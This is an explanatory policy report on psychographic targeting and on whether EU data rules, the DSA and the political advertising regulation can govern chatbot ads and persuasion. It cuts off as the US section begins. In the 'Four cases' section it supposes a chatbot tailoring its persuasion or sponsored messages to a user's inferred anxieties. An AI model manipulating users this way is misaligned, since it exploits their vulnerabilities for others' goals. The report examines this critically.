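# Rules against psychographic targeting and whether they can govern chatbots

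## Psychographic targeting, and what changes when a chatbot does the profiling

Psychographic targeting means choosing or wording a message to suit a person's inferred personality, values, attitudes or emotional state. Demographic targeting uses age, income or address, and contextual advertising uses what a person is reading or asking about at that moment. An insurer that sends one burglar-alarm offer to every homeowner over fifty is using demographic targeting. If it sends a picture of a broken window to homeowners it believes are fearful and a picture of a tidy hallway to those it believes are house-proud, it is using psychographic targeting.

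Marketers were sorting customers by lifestyle and values more than half a century ago, mostly through surveys. Psychographic targeting became a political issue in 2018, when newspapers reported that the consultancy Cambridge Analytica had built personality profiles of American voters from Facebook data. Lawmakers in the European Union and the United States have since responded mostly by limiting the data that companies may collect and use for targeting. These limits do not fit chatbots well (AI systems that converse in ordinary language, including general assistants and companion apps), because a chatbot can pick up a person's traits from the conversation itself and act on them in its next sentence.

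Much of the work on psychographic targeting describes personality with the Big Five, a model that psychologists arrived at by studying which descriptive words people tend to apply together. The five traits are:

- openness to experience (curiosity, a taste for new ideas)
- conscientiousness (order, planning, self-discipline)
- extraversion (sociability, energy in company)
- agreeableness (warmth, trust, willingness to give way)
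- neuroticism (proneness to worry, self-doubt and low mood)

Each trait is a scale, and most people score near the middle. Questionnaire respondents rate how well statements such as "I worry about things" describe them, and their score for a trait is the average of their ratings on its statements. Traits are fairly stable over years, but emotional states change, so someone low in neuroticism can still have a bad day. Targeting can use either traits or emotional states, and a short conversation gives evidence about both without showing which is which.

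### The older process, and where a rule can bind

Take a campaign of the kind that firms could run on social networks in the 2010s. It begins by collecting data: the pages people like, the things they buy, the groups they join. Next comes the inference, a conclusion about a person drawn from other information about them. For this the campaign needs a smaller set of volunteers who have taken a personality questionnaire and also shared their likes. A statistical model learns from the volunteers which likes go with which scores. In its simplest form the prediction is a weighted sum:

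predicted neuroticism = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if the person has liked page i and 0 if not, and the constant b and the weights w come from the volunteers' data. The campaign then applies the formula to millions of people who never answered a questionnaire. EU data protection law calls this profiling, a term that covers automated processing of personal data to evaluate or predict a person's characteristics or behaviour.

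The prediction for any one person is rough, but the campaign only needs it to be right on average. It sorts people into groups, such as the fifth with the highest predicted neuroticism, and writes a different message for each group. A platform delivers the messages. The campaign then counts clicks, sales or sign-ups for each pairing of group and message, drops the pairings that do badly, and repeats the process. In *The Persuasion Pipeline*, a study of marketing to young Californians written for the advocacy group Center for Digital Democracy, Kopp (2026) divides the current version of this process into six layers, from data collection to measurement, and stresses that they form a loop in which each round's results improve the next.

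A law can regulate this process at four points. An input-data limit restricts which personal data a company may collect or use for targeting, and with what consent. A law can also restrict the inference by treating the guess "high in neuroticism" as sensitive information in its own right. A use limit restricts what a company may do with the guess, however the company obtained it, so the insurer could hold the score but could not use it to choose an advertisement. A conduct rule forbids a way of influencing people, such as manipulation, regardless of the data used.

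In the older process, collection, modelling and delivery happen at different times, often in different firms, and each leaves something an investigator can examine, such as a database, a contract or a file of advertisements. This is a large part of the appeal of limits on input data. A rule that cuts off access to people's likes leaves the model without the inputs for its weighted sum.

### The same process inside one conversation

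Imagine a user who opens a chatbot late at night, pastes in an email asking her manager for a Friday off, and asks if it reads all right. The chatbot says it does. She changes the opening and asks again, then asks whether she should add a reason, since it's a busy month and she doesn't want the request to look bad. After the third version, she turns to spreadsheets, which she needs to get better at. She has found two courses, one for beginners and one a level up. She types that the beginners' course is probably safer, because everyone else on her team learned this ages ago.

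She has not mentioned anxiety or confidence, but a friend reading over her shoulder would guess at both from her rechecking, her fuss over a routine request, and the way she measures herself against her colleagues. A language model trained on enormous amounts of human writing has the same evidence. It can use that evidence in its next sentence by telling her that lots of people start exactly here, that the beginners' course gives refunds, and that nobody at work needs to know.

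She typed the evidence herself to get help with an email, so nobody had to gather any beforehand. OpenAI uses this as a selling point, telling advertisers that in ChatGPT "people share richer context", which makes for more personalised advertising.

Inferring a trait and writing the message have also become one step. A language model generates each part of its reply from the whole conversation so far, so signs of worry can shape the wording without the system ever labelling her "anxious" or putting her in a group. Her next reply then shows whether the message worked. If she says she feels better about it now, the chatbot can keep reassuring her in the same way.

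A chatbot can profile a user without ever storing a profile. Live inference is an inference that a chatbot draws during a conversation and can act on in the same conversation, with or without storing it. Kopp likewise contrasts the durable profile that privacy law is written for with judgements that a system makes, uses and discards in the moment. She advocates tighter rules, but the technical point doesn't depend on her politics. Chatbots with a memory can do both. For example, they can note that a user responds well to reassurance and use that in the next day's conversation.

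### Four cases

How much any of this matters depends on what the company does with the guess. Four uses recur often enough to need names.

In case 1, chats feed a profile that selects ads in another product. This is the older process with a much better source of data. For example, the next morning the woman with the spreadsheet problem opens a photo-sharing app owned by the same company and sees an ad for a programme on confidence at work.

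In case 2, the chatbot's owner places an ad beside the answer and chooses it from the current conversation. An ad for a spreadsheet course next to a question about spreadsheet courses is ordinary contextual advertising. It becomes psychographic targeting if the system has six spreadsheet ads to choose from and picks the one promising that nobody will laugh at you. The two look much alike to the user.

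In Case 3, the chatbot puts the sponsor's message inside its answer and words it to suit the inferred trait. It recommends the sponsor's course in its own voice, as part of the advice she asked for, and emphasizes refunds and privacy because she seems nervous.

Case 4 has no sponsor. The assistant adapts its own persuasion to the trait. Say its answer favours the harder course. It could set out the two syllabuses, or it could work on her wish not to be the slow one on the team. Nobody has paid for anything, so a law that depends on there being an advertiser has nothing to attach to. Case 4 may well be the most common of the four, since most attempts to persuade someone take some account of who they are. (Whether tailoring of this sort persuades any better than a good plain argument is a separate, empirical question.)

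### Personalisation that helps

Read literally, the definition of psychographic targeting covers speaking kindly to a nervous person. Many of the ways chatbots adapt to individuals are harmless or good, and a rule that covered them all would be a bad one.

Berrick and Gray (2025), in *Concepts in AI Governance*, written for the non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, define personalisation broadly, as features that adapt to a user's preferences, behaviour, history or context. They grant that on a loose reading every language model is personalised, because it responds to each user's own prompt. Their examples of useful personalisation include a tutor that tracks which concepts a student has grasped and a coding assistant that learns a developer's conventions. They also reproduce an example from Meta, whose assistant learns from a breakfast request that the user is vegan and stops suggesting omelettes.

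In these examples the adaptation serves the user's own goal. Targeting uses the trait to move her towards someone else's goal, such as a sale or a vote. That seems the right place for the line, though the difference is hard to see from outside and some cases are borderline. Berrick and Gray report that some researchers think a mental health support system must understand a user's present emotional state to be any use. A flat ban on inferring emotion would therefore prevent careful replies as well as exploitative ones. The two kinds of goal can also mix. Chatbot companies build these features largely because users ask for them, according to Berrick and Gray, but the companies also know that personalisation can bring longer sessions and higher conversion rates (the share of people who go on to buy). A reassuring tone may both help the user and raise subscriptions, and no single sentence in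 the chat will show which consideration produced it.

### Who carried ads in December 2026

In November 2024 this was mostly speculation. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots* (2024) described search ads in Microsoft's Copilot and Google's plan to put ads in its AI Overviews, the written summaries at the top of search results. At the time, OpenAI said it had no interest in ads for ChatGPT, but it began testing them fifteen months later.

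The most complete comparison is Zoltan's *Which AI Chatbots Show Ads?* (2026). He checked the companies' own help and news pages on 6 December 2026, but relied on press reports for Grok and Perplexity.

| Product | Ads in the chat? | What can feed the ads | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Yes, on the Free and Go plans | Current chat and rough location; with personalisation on, past chats, memory and ad clicks | 2 |
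| Microsoft Copilot | Yes, for signed-in users without Microsoft 365 | Current chat; with personalisation on, chat history, memories and other Microsoft data | 2 |
| Google AI Mode and AI Overviews | Yes; inside the AI answer only in English, in 12 countries, none in the EU | The search; with personalisation on, the Google ad profile | 2 |
| Amazon's Alexa shopping assistant and Alexa+ | Yes | Amazon activity | 2 |
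| Meta AI | No, but chats shape ads on Facebook and Instagram, except in the EU, UK and South Korea | Typed and spoken chats, apart from topics Meta lists as sensitive | 1 |
| Gemini app, Claude, Perplexity | No | – | – |
| Grok | Announced in 2025; no launch found | – | – |

Meta AI is the clearest example of chat history being used for ads elsewhere, and Zoltan found no setting that turns this off. The Gemini app's place in his table may soon change, since Google was reportedly hiring someone to bring ads to it. In June 2026, Kopp found that seven of nine companies were confirmed or likely to be showing ads in AI chat or using chats to target ads. Zoltan's table lists five of those seven as doing so. The other two are Snap, which his comparison leaves out, and xAI, which develops Grok.

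ChatGPT's ads are by far the best documented. OpenAI began testing them in the United States on 9 February 2026. By 21 October, according to its *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns. According to OpenAI's help page for users, *Ads in ChatGPT*, ads are labelled and appear under the answer, and OpenAI keeps them away from personal health, mental health and politics, and from accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s. Advertisers receive totals of views and clicks but never the chats. With personalisation on, OpenAI also keeps a list of topics for choosing ads, which users can inspect and delete, so it has a stored profile as well as the current conversation. Zoltan reports that personalisation is on by default wherever OpenAI offers it, but in August Help Net Security's *Free ChatGPT users get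 ads picked from whatever they just asked about* described a choice that users make before any ads are personalised.

To choose an ad, software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its meaning) and looks for ads with similar embeddings, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026). A language model separately reads the chat and suggests candidates. The candidates then enter what OpenAI's guide for advertisers, *Ads in ChatGPT: The Basics*, calls a relevance-weighted, second-price auction. In the textbook version, the platform multiplies each bid by a relevance score, the highest product wins, and the winner pays just enough to win. If one advertiser bids $5 a click with a relevance of 0.2 and another bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5, their products are 1.0 and 1.5, so the second wins and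 pays $2 a click.

OpenAI does not list personality among its signals. The guide refers to the "context and intent" of the conversation. But advertisers can ask the system to aim for purchases, and a system that predicts purchases from a whole conversation could come to favor signs of worry even if nobody chose worry as a criterion. Nobody has shown that ChatGPT does this.

The wording of the ads is also being fitted more closely to the conversation. OpenAI's *Creating ads for ChatGPT Ads* (2026) advises advertisers to supply many variations for each product, each with a different angle, so that the system can match them to more conversations. Older campaigns wrote one message for fearful people and another for sociable people, and had to work out who was which. Now the advertiser writes the angles and OpenAI does the matching. Since 29 October 2026, the system can also rewrite headlines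 and descriptions in real time to fit the conversation, as the Italian trade site Engage reported in *ChatGPT Ads, l’AI modifica automaticamente le creatività pubblicitarie in base alle conversazioni* (2026). The feature is on by default, and advertisers can opt out, according to Southern (2026), in *ChatGPT Ads Turns On Automatic Ad Changes By Default*. The rewritten ad is still a labelled box under the answer, so it stays in case 2.

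The OpenAI product closest to case 3 is the Sponsored Agent, which the company announced in September in *Reimagining advertising with AI* and was testing with selected American advertisers. A user who clicks an ad can start a conversation with an agent that the business sponsors. *OpenAI ChatGPT Ads For Sponsored Agents* (Schwartz, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that the user "can explain what matters to them" and ask follow-up questions. OpenAI labels the conversation and keeps it apart from ChatGPT's own answers, so the user knows whose agent it is, but the agent is still there to sell and can respond to what the user reveals. OpenAI says that ads run on separate systems from ChatGPT's ordinary answers and don't influence them, though Zoltan points out that nobody outside the company can verify this.

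Live inference about users is already ordinary, and one advertising safeguard depends on it. According to *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026), a news summary of a company post, OpenAI's guardrails judge whether a conversation is suitable for advertising and help keep ads out of "emotionally vulnerable" contexts. To do that, software has to infer the user's emotional state, or something close to it, before any ad appears. OpenAI uses this inference to withhold ads, but a less scrupulous company could use it to time them, and a rule against drawing the inference would stop both uses.

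In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *ChatGPT Ads expands across Europe* that ads would reach 31 European countries the following week. It said personalised ads were "not initially available" in the European Economic Area or Switzerland, so ads there depend on the current chat, location and language, and not on past chats or memory. This limit would not exclude the evidence about the woman choosing between two spreadsheet courses, because all of it was in her current chat.

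## Limiting the data: EU rules on political advertising, minors and sensitive traits

The European Union has responded to psychographic targeting mainly with input-data limits, and the first argument for them is timing. A company breaks such a limit when it uses the data, which can be weeks before anyone sees a message, whether or not the message works. Early action matters most in elections, because a fine that arrives after the vote can't change the result. Lawmakers wrote in the recitals (the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles) of *Regulation (EU) 2024/900* (2024), which governs political advertising, that a remedy will usually have to be in place before the vote to be effective.

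Manipulation is also hard to prove. An investigator would have to find out what a company had guessed about a voter, show that it chose its wording to exploit that guess, and perhaps show that the voter would otherwise have acted differently. To prove a breach of a data limit, the investigator needs the data and the consent records, and nobody has to have noticed the message. When a campaign sends different messages to different groups, each voter sees only one and rivals and journalists may see none, so a rule that depends on complaints will miss many violations.

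Limiting the data also spares officials from judging the content of advertisements. Deciding whether an advertisement manipulates fearful voters requires judging political speech, and the government of the day may care about the result. An official can check consent records in the same way whether the advertiser is a minister or an anarchist. This is one reason the Regulation does not restrict the content of political advertisements.

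Companies seem to limit their use of chats for advertising in Europe, where Meta does not use them to choose ads and OpenAI launched its ads without drawing on past chats. The law is the obvious reason, though there may be others, and no regulator had to prove harm first.

Despite these advantages, a data limit works only for the data it covers, so much depends on which types of data the rules list.

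### Sensitive data, and data that give it away

The list that EU targeting rules share is in Article 9 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the privacy law that has applied across the EU since 2018. It sets apart certain "special categories" of personal data:

- racial or ethnic origin
- political opinions
- religious or philosophical beliefs
- trade union membership
- genetic data, and biometric data that serve to identify someone
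- health
- sex life and sexual orientation

EU law prohibits collecting, storing or otherwise processing data about sensitive traits unless one of ten exceptions applies. Explicit consent is the exception companies use most readily. Another covers data that the person has manifestly made public.

A company can usually target gay men or Muslims without a database field for sexual orientation or religion, because it can infer these traits from data that seem harmless. The Court of Justice of the European Union has considered such inferences in two cases. The first, C-184/20, concerned a Lithuanian anti-corruption law that required the head of a publicly funded body to declare his private interests, including the name of his spouse or partner, for publication online. A name is not sensitive in itself, but if a man's declaration names another man as his partner, readers can infer the sexual orientation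 of both. In August 2022 the Court held that Article 9 of the GDPR protects data that allow such an inference.

In July 2023 the Court applied the same reasoning to Meta, which is funded by advertising. Germany's competition authority had barred Meta from combining people's Facebook accounts with records of their activity on other sites and apps without their consent. The Court held in C-252/21 that when someone visits a site or app connected with one of the sensitive categories, such as a gay dating app or a political party's website, a social network that collects data on the visit is processing special-category data if the data can reveal the sensitive information. The recitals of the political advertising law restate this and add that it does not matter whether the inference about the person is true or what the company calls the group. A campaign that groups people under "traditional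 family values" because their data suggest a religion is still profiling them by religion.

It is hard to say how far the principle extends. On a narrow reading, Article 9 applies only when a company sorts people by a sensitive trait or when the data plainly indicate one. On a broad reading, it applies whenever someone could deduce the trait from the data. The Court's language favours the broad reading, which protects people from being outed unintentionally. But a good language model can make a fair guess at someone's politics or religion from a few paragraphs about something else, so on that reading nearly every chat log is special-category data, and a company would need explicit consent to store a conversation about recipes. In both of the Court's cases, a single fact (a partner's name, a visit to a particular app) revealed the trait. Applying those rulings to a faint pattern in someone's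 prose would extend them considerably.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a "digital omnibus", a package of amendments to several digital laws. A draft leaked shortly beforehand would have confined most of Article 9 to data that directly reveal a sensitive trait, undoing much of the two judgments. The Commission dropped that change before publication, so the proposal would leave the case law on indirect disclosure in place. It would add an exception to Article 9 for building and running AI systems. Developers would have to take steps to avoid sensitive data and remove any they found. If removal took disproportionate effort, they would have to keep the data out of the system's outputs. The exception seems aimed at sensitive material that ends up in training data by accident, and it's hard to read it as permission to target anyone. The European Parliament and the member states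 must still agree to the proposal.

These protections do not cover personality, moods, or values that fall short of a religious or philosophical belief, because none of these are on the list. Most of the list goes back to a 1981 Council of Europe treaty. It names the kinds of facts for which governments and employers had persecuted people, and scores on personality traits such as neuroticism were not among them.

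A personality score is still personal data (information about an identifiable person), so the GDPR's ordinary rules apply. A company needs a legal ground for computing the score and must stop using it for direct marketing if the person objects. But the company doesn't always need consent, and it doesn't need the explicit consent that Article 9 demands.

The line between personality traits and the sensitive data listed in Article 9 is unclear. Openness to experience correlates modestly with left-leaning politics, so a campaign that selects very open people also selects weakly by political opinion. Neuroticism is even closer to the sensitive categories because Article 9 covers mental health. The woman choosing between two spreadsheet courses showed a tendency to worry. Article 9 probably doesn't cover a guess that she worries, but it does cover a guess that she has an anxiety disorder. The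 same messages could support either guess, so a company that wanted to avoid Article 9 would have good reason to make the first one and label it "responds well to reassurance".

### Advertising on online platforms

Article 26(3) of the European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022), or DSA, bans online platforms from showing anyone an advertisement based on profiling with special categories of data, even if the person consents. The ban covers both commercial and political advertisements and applies to all online platforms except those run by small firms. An online platform is, roughly, a service that stores what its users post and spreads it to the public, such as a social network or marketplace. Whether a chatbot can be one is disputed.

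The rules still allow contextual advertising, in which advertisements are chosen to match the page. A platform may put an advertisement for a halal restaurant beside a post about Ramadan, but it may not show that advertisement to a woman reading about football on the grounds that her earlier reading suggests she is Muslim.

The DSA borrows the terms "profiling" and "special categories" from the GDPR, so two sets of regulators have to apply them, and there is a risk that they will read them differently. In September 2025 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, issued guidelines to prevent this. The EDPB (2025) stressed that companies need both sets of authorities to interpret the two laws coherently.

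The DSA has a wider rule for children. Article 28(2) bans platforms from showing advertisements based on profiling with any of the user's personal data, sensitive or not, once they are "aware with reasonable certainty" that the user is a minor. This is the only EU rule on commercial advertising that clearly covers personality. A platform can't lawfully infer from a fifteen-year-old's likes that she is anxious and then choose an advertisement for acne cream to match, even if she or her parents consent.

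The rule's weak point is how a platform learns that a user is a minor. Article 28(3) does not require it to process extra personal data to find out, because a privacy rule that made every adult upload a passport would undermine privacy. But this also gives platforms a reason not to look too closely. A platform is aware that a girl is a minor if she enters her true date of birth, but this is much less clear if she adds five years to her age and then writes every evening about her Year 9 homework. The company may well hold data from which its own advertising software could estimate her age, but the "reasonable certainty" standard does not clearly require the company to make that estimate.

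Article 28(1) gives platforms more reason to check whether their users are minors. It requires platforms that minors can use to give them a high level of privacy, safety and security. A&L Goodbody's *Protection of minors on online platforms* records that the Commission issued guidelines on this duty on 14 July 2025, after consulting on a draft that May. The guidelines do not bind platforms, but they show how the Commission will judge them. They set out when platforms should check or estimate age, with the strictest checks for services such as pornography and gambling. They also say that platforms should not let AI systems built into their services nudge children for commercial purposes in conversation. This provision governs conduct, and it comes closer to addressing the chatbot problem than Article 28(2) does.

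In September 2026 the Commission proposed a KIDS Act that would set a minimum age of 15 for accounts on social networks and video-sharing services, according to *Global Digital Policy Roundup* (Buza and Yönt Gökcen, 2026). If it becomes law, platforms will have to establish users' ages, which should remove a fair part of the uncertainty over who counts as a known minor, at least for younger children.

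Enforcement of the two advertising bans has been thin. The clearest result under Article 26(3) came without a fine in June 2024, when LinkedIn stopped letting advertisers in the EU target users through the groups they had joined. Civil society groups had complained that group membership might reveal users' politics or religion, and the Commission had asked LinkedIn for information. The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was for breaching transparency duties (ANCOM, *European Commission issues a fine of €120 million to X*). On the same day, the Commission accepted binding commitments from TikTok on advertising transparency. For minors, regulators have relied mainly on the DSA's general duties to assess and reduce risk, which a July 2026 report by the European Board for Digital Services (2026) describes as a key safeguard.

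### Political advertising

Regulation 2024/900 has applied in full since 10 October 2025. Its labelling rules cover print, broadcast and online advertising, but its limits on data apply only to online advertising.

A message counts as political advertising if it comes from a party, a candidate, an elected official or a campaign organisation, or from someone acting for them, unless it is purely private or commercial. Anyone else's message counts if it is "liable and designed to influence" an election, a referendum, voting behaviour or the making of a law or regulation. A charity's paid appeal against a fisheries bill is therefore political advertising, and a supermarket's could be. Authorities consider factors such as the content, sponsor, timing and audience. Opinions that people express in a personal capacity are not covered, nor is editorial content unless a third party has paid for it.

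Advertisements are usually paid for, but the definition also covers an organisation's in-house promotion of its own message. Under the recitals, such activity is relevant only to the data limits. On that wording, a chatbot company that deliberately built its assistant to talk users out of supporting an AI bill could come under the data limits even with no advertiser involved. An assistant that leans to one side without anyone planning it could not, because the message has to be designed to influence.

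The limits apply to targeting techniques and ad-delivery techniques. Targeting techniques use personal data to show an advertisement only to certain people or to exclude certain people. For example, a party might ask a platform to show its advertisement to women over fifty. Ad-delivery techniques use automated processing of personal data to increase an advertisement's circulation, reach or visibility. The party might ask for "as many clicks as possible", and the platform's software then works out who tends to click. Lawmakers covered both because the software can pick an audience that the party never asked for.

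Both definitions are about who receives the advertisement. A chatbot already has its audience and can adapt its wording instead of selecting recipients. Each reworded version is arguably a separate advertisement addressed to one person, and the Regulation's definition of a political advertisement as a single instance of political advertising supports this reading. But the drafters clearly had the selection of recipients in mind.

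Article 18 allows these techniques only if three conditions hold together:

1. The controller (whoever decides why and how to use the data) collected the data from the person concerned. That rules out purchased lists.
2. The person has given explicit consent to the use of the data for political advertising, separately from any other consent.
3. The technique involves no profiling with special categories of data.

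An advertiser cannot use consent to avoid the third condition, because the recitals rule out the GDPR's exceptions. The advertiser must also still meet the second condition even if the person has made the data public.

The campaign of the 2010s would have failed this test. Its volunteers might have agreed to the scoring, but the millions of other people it scored had not, and it had not collected their data from them. A platform could, however, ask its own users for separate consent to political advertising and use the likes of those who agree to work out who is high in neuroticism. It could then send those people a party's message about burglars and the other consenting users one about taxes. Article 18 does not stop this, as long as the scores reveal nothing about health, politics or another listed trait. So the EU's strictest data rule permits psychographic targeting in its plainest form.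 The recitals name the exploitation of voters' vulnerabilities as one of the harms to prevent, but the articles protect against it only through consent or where the vulnerability is a listed trait.

Companies also may not keep asking for consent after a person has refused it by automated means, such as a browser signal. They must give anyone who declines an equivalent way to use the service without political advertising, a requirement that draws on the Meta judgment of 2023.

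The rule on young people depends on the voting age. Nobody may target a person whom they know "with reasonable certainty" to be at least one year under it, and as in the DSA, they need not process more data to find out. This protects everyone under 17 where the voting age is 18, and everyone under 15 in Austria, where it is 16. A seventeen-year-old in France could in theory consent to targeted political advertising, but Article 28(2) of the DSA would still forbid it on a social network that knows her age.

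Parties, foundations and other non-profit bodies may write to their members, former members and subscribers without meeting the conditions, provided they rely only on subscription data. They lose this exemption if they choose who gets which message. A party can send every member the same newsletter, but it needs consent from members it believes are anxious before sending them a gloomier one.

The Regulation adds transparency duties that could be very useful to an investigator. Each political advertisement must carry a label giving its sponsor, the vote it relates to, and whether anyone used targeting or ad-delivery techniques. A fuller notice gives the amounts paid and where the money came from. Anyone who targets must publish a policy, keep records of the parameters and assess the risks to fundamental rights every year. They must also tell recipients which groups they targeted, what categories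 of data they used and whether they used an AI system. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU may not buy advertising about it.

National authorities can fine a company up to 6% of its yearly worldwide turnover for breaching the transparency duties. Data protection authorities can fine it up to the GDPR maximum of €20 million or 4% of that turnover, whichever is higher, for breaching the data limits. The maximum fine for a very large platform is therefore higher for omitting a label than for targeting voters by religion.

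| Rule | Who is bound | Which data | Effect of consent | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 9 | Almost anyone who processes personal data | Special categories, including data that reveal them indirectly | Explicit consent lifts the ban | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| DSA, Article 26(3) | Online platforms, except small firms | Profiling with special categories to show ads | None | 6% of worldwide turnover |
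| DSA, Article 28(2) | Online platforms, except small firms | Profiling with any personal data of a known minor to show ads | None | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| Regulation 2024/900, Article 18(1) | Controllers that target or deliver online political ads | Any personal data | Explicit, separate consent is necessary, but cannot permit profiling with special categories | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
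| Regulation 2024/900, Article 18(2) | Controllers that target or deliver online political ads | Any personal data of someone known to be a year or more under voting age | None | €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

### Meta and Google withdraw

Google and Meta, which dominated online political advertising in Europe, chose to stop carrying it in the EU rather than try to meet these conditions. Google announced its decision in November 2024 and Meta on 25 July 2025, according to PPC Land's *Extensive regulation kills digital political advertising in EU* (2025). Meta's ban took effect on 6 October, four days before the Regulation applied in full. The news site Pulse-Z estimated the lost spending at about €87 million a year, based on the 2024 European Parliament elections. LinkedIn and TikTok already banned political advertisements.

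In *Ending Political, Electoral and Social Issue Advertising in the EU* (2025), Meta complained of "extensive restrictions on ad targeting and delivery" and said it could either leave or sell a product that didn't work for advertisers or users, with no guarantee that regulators would accept it. Google also cited legal uncertainty, as well as the lack of a reliable central database of all the votes in 27 countries, which is a problem for recognising and labelling political advertisements. Google had already limited the targeting of election advertisements to age, gender and postcode in 2019, so Article 18 probably affected it less than it affected Meta.

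The complaint about uncertainty was partly justified. The Commission published its guidelines in October 2025, after both companies had announced their decisions, and they deal mainly with identifying political advertising and with transparency, as the European Commission's *Transparency and targeting of political advertising* explains. The data protection authorities were responsible for guidance on Article 18. The EDPB (2026) was still gathering information on how targeting works in practice at an event on 27 March 2026, more than five months after the rules began to apply. But Article 18 applies only to techniques that use personal data, and either company could have sold political advertisements without using any, as newspapers and cinemas routinely do.

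Hungary's election on 12 April 2026 was one of the first national elections after the withdrawal. The Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties), a campaign group that monitored the race, found in *Hungary's Online Political Advertising Market in Transition* (2026) that the bans had not reduced attempts to influence voters online. The attempts had moved into undeclared advertisements, pages posing as local news, fake accounts and paid influencers. One pro-government group spent at least €200,000 on 183 political advertisements on Meta's services after the ban. Meta eventually classed 84% of them as political, often after they had reached a large audience. A profile created on 30 March with a photograph of a Russian businessman ran at least 34 advertisements for about €5,000, and at least 6.8 million users saw them before Meta took many of them down.

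Alliance4Europe's *The Enforcement Gap* (2026) shows how advertisers got around the removals. A Facebook page called Kutyakalandok ran 121 advertisements for five AI-generated videos between 20 February and 10 April. Meta recognised every one as political and removed individual advertisements, usually within a day. In 96% of observed cases, the page republished the same material the day the old advertisement ended or the day after, which kept it in front of voters almost continuously for 50 days. Meta judged advertisements one at a time and seems never to have acted on the repeated republishing.

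The best figures come from Cyprus, which voted in May. *EU Political Ad Rules Leave Elections Open to Foreign Manipulation* (Carolan, 2026) reports that researchers at the Mediterranean Digital Media Observatory searched the platforms' advertising libraries for the parties and all 753 candidates. They found at least 2,457 political advertisements that had passed Meta's checks, many bought through candidates' official accounts. One candidate continued advertising after 19 violations. On TikTok they found 887 advertisements from 67 advertisers, spread across all 15 registered parties. Meta had removed under 1% of the advertisements while they were running. In the 30 hours after the researchers met Meta to discuss their findings, 687 takedown notices appeared. The project took two people about a month each, which suggests that the platforms could have done the same search themselves.

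Google did far better in Cyprus, where the researchers found one offending advertiser with 15 advertisements. They attributed this to Google's checks on advertisers' identity, whereas Meta mostly asked advertisers whether their advertisement was political. Google looked worse in Hungary, where it took down none of the 15 advertisements that monitors reported, though they were much like ones Meta had already removed. Both results would make sense if identity checks keep most political advertisers out and Google does little about those who get in.

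These studies concern evasion of the companies' own bans, and none found a campaign sorting voters by personality. But when a buyer passes off a political advertisement as commercial, the platform's ordinary system uses personal data to decide who sees it. Many of the undeclared advertisements therefore probably broke Article 18 as well, since their recipients are unlikely to have consented to political use of their data.

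Public enforcement has barely begun. Hungary had no working authority for the Regulation during the campaign, so nobody could do much at national level about sponsors who hid their activities. Much of the responsibility for the large platforms falls on Ireland, where Meta, Google and TikTok have their European headquarters. Coimisiún na Meán's *Transparency & Targeting of Political Advertising Regulation* describes how the media regulator, the electoral commission and the data protection authority divide the work there. In September 2026, The Irish Times' *Politician advertisements continue on Meta despite ban introduced last year* (2026) reported that Irish politicians were still advertising on Meta, which rejected the advertisements once alerted to them. The Commission launched a pilot of its public repository of online political advertisements only on 12 October 2026, a year after the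 rules took effect. In November Michael McGrath, the commissioner responsible, hosted a meeting on early experience with the rules, and one of its aims was to "ease compliance", according to the European Commission's *Implementation dialogue on the application of the Political Advertising Regulation* (2026).

People who care about the same things disagree sharply about whether the platforms' withdrawal from political advertising is a success. EPD, a network of democracy organisations, argues that a law on political advertising services has lost most of its purpose if nobody offers them. Researchers at AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme, worry that there is less evidence to study until the EU's repository works, since the platforms' old advertising libraries were flawed but could be studied. Open Terms Archive's *Political Advertising After the TTPA* treats the withdrawal more as an admission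 that the platforms had not built their advertising systems to produce the records a public transparency regime requires, a fault that existed before the law exposed it.

The sharpest criticism comes from Who Targets Me, a group that has spent years tracking political advertisements and wants more transparency. Its *The AfD are the biggest winners of the EU’s political ad regulation* (2026) argues that lawmakers should have stopped at transparency and the verification of advertisers, and that the platforms would probably have stayed if they had. In the three months before Germany's 2025 federal election, political advertisers spent about €14 million on the major platforms. The far-right AfD accounted for 2.75% of it, or roughly €385,000, while the Greens spent about ten times as much and the centre-right CDU and centre-left SPD about five times as much each. The ban therefore affected parties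 in and near the centre most. It did not cover unpaid posts, with which the AfD does well, and Who Targets Me thinks this probably helped to shape the state election in Saxony-Anhalt in September 2026.

The spending figures are good evidence of which parties lost a campaign tool, but much weaker evidence of how that loss affected votes. The AfD doubled its vote share in the 2025 election while its rivals were still buying all the advertising they wanted, so it is unlikely that the advertising was holding the party back by much.

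The German journalist Dachwitz (2026), in *Mit ihrem Verbot helfen Meta und Google der AfD*, agrees that the AfD benefits but doesn't want the advertisements back. Campaigners in three German states told his outlet, Netzpolitik, that the predicted decline in political debate had not happened. They were holding more events, putting up more posters and spending their advertising money with regional media and cinemas. He thinks the problem is that parties now depend for their reach on algorithms that reward whatever provokes the most reaction. He would rather politicians argued about how social networks rank posts than about when they can buy advertisements again.

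The Regulation has largely succeeded in limiting how advertisers who obey it use data, because they can no longer pay Meta or Google to pick out voters for them. It did this by driving the two companies' political advertising out of the market, which also removed the law's main reward for compliance, a visible and properly labelled advertisement. Advertisers who ignore the ban face little more than having their advertisements removed. The overall effect on voters is less clear. They benefit when a party shows a cinema advertisement to a whole town, because it can't tailor the message to one person's anxieties. But some of the persuasion has moved to feeds and influencers, where Liberties found that it is much harder to see who is paying, and where a data rule written for advertisements often doesn't apply.

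## Punishing deception: enforcement after Cambridge Analytica

The United States has no general privacy law like the GDPR, and when the Cambridge Analytica story broke in 2018, federal law did little to stop a company from scoring voters' personalities. American authorities still pursued the companies involved, mostly for making false statements. The main enforcer was the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, which relied on a law that has banned "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce since 1938.

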